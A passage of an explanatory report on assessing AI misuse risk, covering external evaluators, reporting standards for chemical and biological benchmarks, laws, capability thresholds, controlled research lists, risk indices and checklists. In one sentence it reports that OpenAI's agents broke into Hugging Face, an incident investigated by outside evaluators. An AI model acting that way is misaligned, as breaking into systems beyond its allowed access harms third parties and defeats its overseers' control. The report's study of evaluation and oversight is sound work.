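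Righetti's reviewers were likely to share errors because they all worked with the same six parameters and read Righetti's reasoning first, which can pull estimates toward it. Righetti acknowledges this risk of anchoring and presents it as a tradeoff for giving reviewers more information. The earlier survey by the Forecasting Research Institute avoided anchoring because its participants did not see Righetti's estimates. However, it is not a fully independent check, since it supplied the superforecasters, as well as some of the evidence for Righetti's parameters.

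Despite their agreement, the reviewers also missed some mistakes. The published report still contains the errors mentioned earlier about expected deaths and OpenAI's definition of severe harm. One table also describes a parameter as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, although the survey uses it as a success rate. None of these errors changes the main estimates, but each could mislead someone who uses those estimates.

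The review showed that people with different backgrounds did not find the estimates absurd. It also identified specific disagreements. The median superforecaster's estimate of how likely science graduates are to attempt an attack was about three times Righetti's, and both groups of reviewers thought people without scientific training were less likely to overcome practical obstacles than Righetti did. Researchers can look for evidence on these points, even though they can't test the final probability. The review is therefore stronger evidence that the reasoning is defensible than that the numbers are right.

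### STREAM and the quality of published reports

Most outsiders can review only what a developer publishes, usually in a system card or other model report. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for such reports after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard covers benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse, and follows the example of the CONSORT guidelines, which set out what a report on a clinical trial should contain.

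STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

- **Threat relevance:** which misuse the test concerns, what result would indicate or rule out a dangerous capability, and an example question
- **Test construction and grading:** the number and type of questions, and who graded the answers and how
- **Elicitation:** which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were active, and how they tried to bring out its best performance
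- **Performance:** typical scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions
- **Baseline:** how human experts did on the same test, or another suitable comparison
- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, how long the developer had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements

Some criteria are alternatives to each other, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving it to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and including that party's statement in the report.

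STREAM measures how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A developer could satisfy every criterion by fully describing a poor test. But readers could then see that the test was poor, which they cannot do when the report gives only a score.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, which were among the most detailed available. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion fully or in part. The reporting on any single test met fewer. OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least in part for one test of laboratory protocols, but 8 of 22 for another test. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19.

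Missing details can change what a result seems to mean. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent on a virology test, so the newer model seemed no better. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's creators asked the models to identify all the correct answers, which is harder, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 35 percent. In its report, Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others.

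No report met the remaining seven criteria. None included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete description of what evidence would have changed its conclusion. The last omission is the most serious for anyone checking whether the results support the conclusion about risk, because a developer that does not say in advance what result would worry it can reinterpret almost any score as reassuring.

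All three researchers also helped write STREAM. The developers had published their reports before the standard existed. At least two analysts discussed each judgment, and the companies could object. The scores describe practice in early 2025, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. Their study also leaves out uplift trials and red-teaming, which STREAM does not yet cover.

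Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, gives similar advice in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which recommends that evaluators state a test's purpose and methods, the exact system tested, and the uncertainty of the results.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, developers have limited legal duties to involve outside evaluators. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, but allows them to do this internally. Developers can also sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models in addition to internal testing.

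Under the code, a developer needs no outside evaluator if the model is similarly safe to one it has already assessed, or if the developer searches early and cannot find anyone qualified. If the search fails, the developer has to take the added uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The exception for similarly safe models saves effort on minor updates, but the developer has to judge correctly that the new model is similarly safe.

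California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must report how much third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so. Developers may redact information, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to suitable people within the company, but it does not list private evaluators among the recipients.

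OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its response to both sets of rules, states that the company "may" obtain input from external experts, including independent evaluators. That wording gives OpenAI more freedom than the EU code does.

In the United States, three major federal proposals would give the government a stronger role, but none is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Until Congress acts, outside review depends mostly on voluntary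 commitments, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

### Secrets that reviewers need

A reviewer of a misuse assessment may need the same details that would help an attacker, such as the steps of an attack and the points where a model helped. Publishing all of these details would be irresponsible, but reviewers cannot seriously check an assessment if the developer withholds everything. McCaslin and colleagues propose sharing the details with a few trusted reviewers, which solves most of this problem. The public then has to trust the reviewers' summary, but that is better than having only the developer's word.

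Assessments are harder to review when they depend on classified knowledge. Most private evaluators could not properly review an assessment of nuclear weapons risk, for example, even with complete access to the model. Government institutes are better placed to do it, but they may be unable to explain their conclusions.

Commercial secrets also limit what reviewers can publish. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), which again concerns AI research and not misuse, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other AI developers. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Readers can therefore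 tell how much they are taking on trust, but they still cannot check METR's reasoning against the evidence.

A confidentiality agreement could prevent a reviewer from speaking publicly when a developer misrepresents the results, unless it gives the reviewer the right to do so. Goldstein and Sastry mention proposals for a legal "safe harbor" that would protect researchers who test models in good faith.

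In October 2026, a dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers raised the related question of what employees may tell evaluators. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak and Mikita Balesni link their dismissals to their contact with outside safety organizations. The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, says the company cited her access to an executive's email, which she had once needed for work and had asked to have removed.

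OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired repeatedly broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. The company denies that the firings were about safety or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the researchers feared OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify giving auditors less access. OpenAI replied that it remained committed to outside evaluation.

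The company has not published the specific violations, so outsiders cannot judge which account is right. Either way, clear written rules on what staff may share would help both sides, because employees who are unsure of the rules may say too little to an evaluator or disclose something they shouldn't.

### Short access and paid reviewers

Brief access mostly weakens the review of tests. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) tested the model through the standard API on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model did so well that METR could not use the tasks to establish an upper limit on its abilities, and said it would need to develop more hard ones. METR relied partly on trends from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. If the question had been whether the model could carry out an attack, such a test could not have ruled it out.

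Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model shortly before release is not enough. Apollo wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The paper's main examples also concern AI systems that act on their own during development. The final version is the right one to test for misuse by customers, but longer access would still help testers elicit the model's capabilities, and they would need access to the company to check whether its filters and monitoring work as it claims.

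Companies have partly accepted this argument. Anthropic is working with METR, the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that the arrangement falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

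The developer often pays for the review, and an evaluator who hopes for another contract may hesitate to report unfavorable findings. More than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which addresses this problem. The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also say AI companies should not own or govern evaluators or do other significant business with them. Finally, they want companies to use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements, which would make it harder for a company to rely on the most lenient one.

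Anthropic's conditions are similar in part, since it says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Its agreement with Accenture is harder to judge by the Forum's standard. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so readers of its evaluations would need to know how much of that business involves Anthropic's models.

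Some payment arrangements put more pressure on reviewers than others. Righetti's reviewers received a fixed sum for one survey, whatever they concluded, so they had little to gain from agreeing. An evaluator whose budget comes mainly from one developer faces much more pressure to agree, even if no single payment depends on a finding. Public money or a common fund could reduce that dependence, but as Anthropic acknowledges, there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

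## Comparison with other ways of assessing dual use

Specialists can spend weeks writing, testing and reviewing a single misuse case, while a funding agency may have thousands of research proposals to consider. Many decisions about dual use therefore rest on simpler methods. A developer may set a capability level that triggers precautions, a government may list the kinds of research that need permission, analysts may score technologies against each other, and researchers may fill in a checklist about their own work. People can usually apply these methods without describing an attacker, even if the methods' designers had one in mind.

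### Capability thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds for each category it tracks. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented route to such harm. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too.

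These thresholds began as misuse cases. In biology and chemistry, a model is rated High if it gives a novice with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. This definition still includes an actor, a baseline and a kind of harm. A model is rated Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can be connected to laboratory equipment and complete the whole process without a person.

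OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models behind the thresholds, and testers then only have to find out whether a new model has reached a threshold. This saves a lot of work, but the tests can miss part of the original concern. For instance, OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and uses them as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category, so a model that was much better at chemistry than at biology might seem to be below the threshold when it had crossed it.

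METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that twelve companies had published policies on severe risks by December 2025, and that nine of the policies contained capability thresholds. To set its thresholds, Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow one. Meta asks how much a model would help someone carry out a threat scenario. Magic and xAI rely more on benchmark scores, which are less directly tied to what an attacker would do.

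Companies also use the same words for different levels. If a model significantly lowered the barriers for a low-skilled person to make a known biological weapon, Microsoft would classify it as Critical. Under OpenAI's definitions it would only be High, because the weapon is not new and a person still does part of the work. A reader comparing two companies' models by their labels could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

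Regulators have also adopted the method. Under the EU's code of practice, as quoted by METR, developers should define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. Adding risk estimates to these tiers is optional. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

The best-known use of a threshold so far is OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its model Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, the company reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments. It isolated the model more strictly, began monitoring all agentic use of Astra, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

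The April 2025 version of the framework called for a halt to development at the Critical level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. The August pause was narrower, but it was consistent with the framework if the new requirements counted as those safeguards, or if "cannot rule out" did not yet count as reaching the Critical level. The announcement does not specify which condition applied.

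On September 3, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity and describes stronger protections against harmful use. Before the release, OpenAI had said that only a group of testers could initially use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

SaferAI's objection that thresholds don't measure the risk itself applies to Astra. Astra's abilities were presumably much the same on the day of release as in an isolated test environment, but far more people could try to misuse it after release. OpenAI could tell from the threshold that it needed strong safeguards, but not how much risk remained once they were in place or whether that risk was acceptable.

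Defenders of thresholds reply that they can be tested quickly and that others can check the results. OpenAI argues that frequent releases require tests that keep pace, with occasional deeper studies to confirm that the quick tests still work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes uplift trials as the most direct measure but similarly uses automated benchmarks to decide where fuller evaluation is needed. An outside evaluator with access to the model can also repeat a benchmark and compare the results.

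This reply is strongest for numerical thresholds. OpenAI's definitions contain words such as "meaningful" and "highly dangerous", so two evaluators could agree on every test score and still disagree about the level. Thresholds are good for deciding when to act, but a developer needs something else to decide how much protection is enough. Righetti's bioterrorism model is one attempt to connect the two. It estimates how much the danger to society would grow if AI passed certain thresholds.

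### Lists of controlled research

Biologists have been deciding which work needs special permission for much longer. In 2004, a committee of the US National Research Council chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. It identified seven kinds of "experiments of concern", which would:

- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs
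- make a pathogen more harmful, or a harmless microbe dangerous
- make a pathogen spread more easily
- change which species it can infect
- help it escape detection
- help someone turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon

The Fink committee wanted informed scientists to discuss such experiments before anyone carried them out or published them in full. Researchers only had to compare their plans with the list, without asking who might misuse the results. This suited the problem because researchers cannot know who will read their papers.

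In 2012, the US government's first policy on "dual use research of concern" added a list of 15 agents and toxins. The policy covered a project only if it involved one of these and could produce one of seven effects, which were similar but not identical to Fink's. The list of agents made the policy easier to apply, but it excluded equally worrying work on unlisted pathogens. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) accepts that lists of pathogens give clear rules but warns that they can create an unwarranted sense of security.

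A broader policy followed in 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the policy covered both research of concern and research on enhanced pandemic pathogens, and was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, an executive order directed the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The replacement came out in late July 2026, almost eleven months late.

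The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The term covers work that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes. These outcomes are nearly the same as the effects in the 2012 policy, but they now apply to any biological agent. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the change as a shift in focus from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of the research.

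The policy now combines a list with a risk assessment. If a project could potentially lead to one of the outcomes, an independent body has to review it before an agency can fund it. An outcome counts as potential if experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", but not if it is technically possible but highly unlikely. Reviewers therefore have to judge probabilities, which they mostly did not have to do with the older lists. They do not have to separate misuse from accidents, because either can cause the harm.

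Under the second part of the policy, the government will not fund life science research that involves a "country of concern" or certain foreign institutions and individuals, whatever the experiment. This resembles choosing a threat actor in a misuse case, except that under the policy the actor alone is enough to rule out funding.

As of December 2026, the new system is not fully in operation. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their guidance, and an earlier suspension of funding for potentially dangerous work continues until the guidance and the review bodies exist. The government plans to review the policy at least every four years.

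A good list also fails if nobody applies it. Reason (2025) recounts the complaint that earlier US policies did not stop the most dangerous experiments. A federal review panel saw only a handful of projects after 2017, and work on SARS-like coronaviruses in Wuhan never reached it. Under the new policy, the scientists seeking funding still make the first judgment, and they must state in writing whether their project is covered. The independent body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year, and an institution can lose its federal life science funding for up to five years if an answer is deliberately false.

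### Scores for technologies

Scoring methods rate technologies on several factors so that governments can decide which ones to worry about first. Jonathan Tucker's edited book *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security* (2012) sets out an influential version for biology and chemistry. Analysts first rate how accessible a technology is, how easy it would be to misuse, how much harm could result, and how soon misuse could occur. If the overall risk is high enough, they then judge how governable the technology is, based on whether it consists of equipment or information, how mature it is, how fast it is advancing, how far it has spread, and whether it combines several older technologies.

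Most misuse cases don't consider how governable a technology is, though this can change the decision. A machine that only three companies make and a computer program that anyone can copy might be equally dangerous, but export controls would work much better on the machine. Tucker's approach leads to a different mix of laws, guidelines and voluntary measures for each.

The US National Academies' 2018 report *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* set out a framework for assessing synthetic biology. *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies* (DiEuliis, Imperiale and Berger, 2024) describes the framework's four factors: how usable the technology is, how usable the result would be as a weapon, what an actor would need, and how well society could prevent or limit the harm. The framework is closer to use-case analysis than the other scoring methods are because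 it considers actors and looks for bottlenecks. However, it produces a relative ranking. The 2018 report ranked recreating known disease-causing viruses near the top and using gene drives (genetic changes that spread through a population by inheritance) to alter humans at the bottom.

A ranking of this kind is fairly easy to revise because it gives separate reasons for each factor. For example, DiEuliis and colleagues reconsider the microbiome, the microbes that live in and on the body. In 2018, the main obstacle to misusing it was that it was poorly understood. Research has since removed much of that obstacle, so the technology is more usable. But most treatments that alter the microbiome last two weeks at best and require large, regular doses, so it may still make a poor weapon.

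DiEuliis and colleagues think the framework probably still works for conventional biological agents. They are less sure about technologies whose misuse would harm the economy or national security in other ways, such as building materials that contain living cells. They also object that hardly any framework weighs benefits together with risks, an objection that applies to most misuse assessments too.

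The newest major example is the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), by the research organization RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The tools it covers work directly with biological data, for example to design proteins or predict a pathogen's properties. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, describes the method's six steps. The researchers defined eight categories, found 1,131 tools, and chose 57 advanced ones. They recorded when and where these had appeared, assessed each tool's misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability, and combined the results into a composite score.

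RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 tools fell into the "Red" band, which indicates high concern, and 15 into "Amber", which calls for a closer look at each case. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Bengio and colleagues add that 61.5 percent of the Red tools, or eight of the 13, were fully open source. The 57 were a selection of leading tools, so these shares cannot be assumed to hold for all 1,131.

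Composite scores hide the separate ratings that readers need to tell different risks apart, a weakness Kaplan and Garrick would have recognized. If an index averages two ratings from 1 to 5, a tool rated 5 for dangerous capability and 1 for availability gets the same score as a tool rated 3 for both. The first might call for guarding against theft, and the second for talking to the developers about safeguards.

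There is also no record of outcomes that could be used to calibrate the bands. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), which sorts biological AI into risk tiers, presents them as an aid to coordination, not as a validated scoring system. The tiers depend on capability, accessibility and possible consequences together. Protein design, for example, is a moderate risk in general but a leading concern when the user can also have the designs made.

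Some scores take the attacker into account. *BioTIER* (2026) describes another RAND tool that combines an assessment of an actor's capacity with risk factors for modifying an organism. As a score includes more details about the attacker and the modification, it becomes more like a set of short misuse cases, and each entry takes more expert time.

### Checklists for researchers

Most researchers will never have their work reviewed by a government or a safety team, so a checklist may be the only assessment it receives. Kaffee, Arora, Talat and Augenstein proposed a checklist for language technology in *Thorny Roses* (2023). They had surveyed researchers in the field and found that a majority worried about misuse of their work but took only limited action against it.

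Kaffee and colleagues designed a checklist to fit into the ethics forms that conferences already require. Authors state whether anyone could use what they release for purposes such as surveillance, military applications, oppression or manipulation, and what they have done about it. They describe possible harms in a sentence or two and do not test whether the misuse would work.

Risk Cards, which Derczynski and colleagues introduced in *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023), are more detailed. Each card describes how one risk from language models could cause harm, to whom and under what conditions, and gives example prompts and outputs. Someone who plans to deploy a model selects the cards that fit the situation, tries to make the model produce the harmful behavior, and records the results. The cards are public, and others can add to them.

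A Risk Card is like a small misuse case that many assessors can reuse. The cards also cover harm without an attacker, such as a model insulting an ordinary user. They work best when the harm lies in the text itself. If the text is only one of many steps, as in a cyberattack, assessors can learn little from a sample output about whether the attack would succeed.

Both methods rely on the honesty and imagination of the people who use them. An author who wants to publish has a reason to answer "no", and a translation specialist may not consider how a police state would use the software. Still, an author who has to write down an answer may notice a problem while it is easy to fix, for instance by withholding a dataset before anyone has copied it.

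### Verdicts on biological AI models

Biological AI models are a useful test of these methods because several groups have assessed them in different ways. Pannu and colleagues began with the outcomes in the 2024 US research policy and described AI capabilities that could help cause each one. They want evaluators to test for these capabilities, starting with those that could lead to a pandemic, and to agree beforehand which results would require which precautions.

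They explicitly reject two alternatives, lists of pathogens and threat scenarios. They agree with an earlier National Academies panel that it is futile to predict exactly how future terrorists or hostile states will try to misuse biology. This is a serious challenge to use-case analysis, because a scenario about one kind of terrorist may not match anyone who ever attempts an attack. A test of a general capability applies to any attacker, and to accidents as well.

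The challenge works better for choosing what to test than for interpreting the result. A model might be excellent at designing something that only a few dozen laboratories could make. Whether that endangers the public depends on who works in those laboratories and who else could gain access. Pannu and colleagues also reintroduce part of the misuse case when they prioritize pandemics, because that choice depends on the harm.

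Their conclusion about the models of early 2025 was mild. Of the capabilities they listed as examples, researchers had fully realized and validated only one, which concerned viruses that evade immunity. The Global Risk Index also covers this concern, since RAND mentions predicting immune evasion as a function of several Red tools, but its count of 13 Red tools gives a much worse impression than one validated capability.

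The two results are compatible because Pannu and colleagues counted capabilities that experiments had confirmed, while the index counted tools, several of which may do the same thing. A tool can also be in the Red band because it makes worrying predictions and anyone can download it, even if nobody has used it to build anything. The index is more useful to a government deciding what to examine next, while the count of validated capabilities is a better guide to what AI has already made possible.

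*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (National Academies, 2025) concluded that no available AI tool could design a new working virus from scratch. Within months, researchers used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria and then produced working viruses from them, which Zakaria cites as a leap in capability. The report's broad conclusion is therefore no longer safe to repeat, but the experiment did not show that AI could start a pandemic, because designing viruses that infect people is a different and harder problem.

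Assessments of single tools can also miss what happens when someone combines tools. Many biological tools are hard to use, which an assessor might count as a barrier to misuse. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that AI agents could manage the initial interactions with such tools, which could lower that barrier. Zakaria also warns against treating technical complexity as a safeguard. A misuse case accounts for combinations more easily because it starts with the attacker's goal and can include every system that helps achieve it.

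Thresholds designed for chatbots may overlook biological tools for a different reason. OpenAI's High level concerns help for novices, but Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, points out that some biological tools could extend the limits of what science can do. Experts would benefit from that first. Thresholds based on computing power may also overlook these tools. Until January 2025, US rules required developers to report biological models trained with more than 10²³ operations, but Zakaria notes that many such tools need only modest computing resources.

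The index differs most sharply from the law. The new US policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless it involves an entity of concern, even if the research produces a model that designs new biological agents. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make such an agent in a laboratory. Scientists in the United States therefore generally need no review under this policy to develop and publish a tool that the index would score Red. Few developers add safeguards of their own, and Bengio and colleagues cite a survey in which only 3 percent of 375 biological AI tools had any.

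Whether that is a gap depends on how much of a barrier the laboratory still is. If making a designed virus remains difficult and conspicuous, a government can wait and control that step, leaving much harmless computer research unrestricted. *Virologist Opinions* defends this kind of restraint and warns that judging by the theoretical potential for misuse alone may overestimate the risk. If laboratory work becomes easy to automate or buy, waiting becomes more dangerous, because nobody can recall a published tool. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* therefore considers reviewing risks and benefits earlier. The trials of laboratory work by novices support the view that the laboratory was still a barrier for beginners in 2025, but they provide little evidence about trained biologists.

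### Strengths and weaknesses of the five methods

| Method | Coverage | Cost | Speed of updating | Secrecy needed | Typical false alarm | Typical missed danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use-case analysis | A few cases in depth | High | Slow | High | An attack nobody would attempt | A case nobody wrote |
| Capability thresholds | A few severe harms, every major model | Moderate | Fast for tests, slower for the levels | Moderate | A capable model that adds little to existing tools | A skill outside the tests |
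| Controlled lists | Every project under the rules | Low per project | Very slow | Low | Vaccine research that matches an entry | Unlisted or undeclared work |
| Scores | Many technologies | Moderate | Slow unless automated | Moderate | A tool that few people could exploit | A dangerous combination of tools |
| Checklists | Any project | Very low | Fast | Low | A remote possibility that an author reports | Anything the author overlooks or conceals |

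The ratings in the table are rough, and a badly designed example of any method could do worse than its rating, but the differences in speed are large. OpenAI changed its view of Astra after only days of testing, while the US government took almost 15 months to replace its research policy. RAND calls existing assessments of biological tools mostly static. It is building an observatory that will search for new tools and partly automate their screening before experts review them.

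How secret a document should be depends on how much it would help someone choose or carry out an attack. The seven outcomes in the US policy are public and contain no instructions. An attacker could use a published list of Red tools to decide what to download, and RAND plans to reserve the observatory's more detailed assessments for trusted government users. Misuse cases with complete task chains are the most sensitive. Pannu and colleagues note that some companies have withheld the content of their biological tests for similar reasons, and suggest a secure system for developers and governments to share these tests.

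A quick method can be useful despite many false alarms if a more careful assessment follows. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 tools are dangerous, and a quick score flags nine of them along with a fifth of the 990 harmless ones. Experts would then have to examine 207 tools instead of 1,000. Only about one in 23 flagged tools would be dangerous, which is too few to justify banning them all but enough to justify examining them. The tenth dangerous tool would be missed because experts would only examine flagged tools.

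Several institutions already combine methods in this way. NIST's draft guideline does so for detailed biological profiles, and the Global Risk Index aims to identify tools that deserve deeper testing. Assessors could also examine a random sample of what the quick method cleared, to catch dangers it missed. The US policy's audits of negative answers do this for research proposals.

The simpler methods also depend on use-case analysis when a new kind of misuse appears, because someone has to describe the misuse before anyone can decide what to measure. OpenAI's thresholds, for example, would not have flagged the conventional weapons work that Anthropic found among its users.
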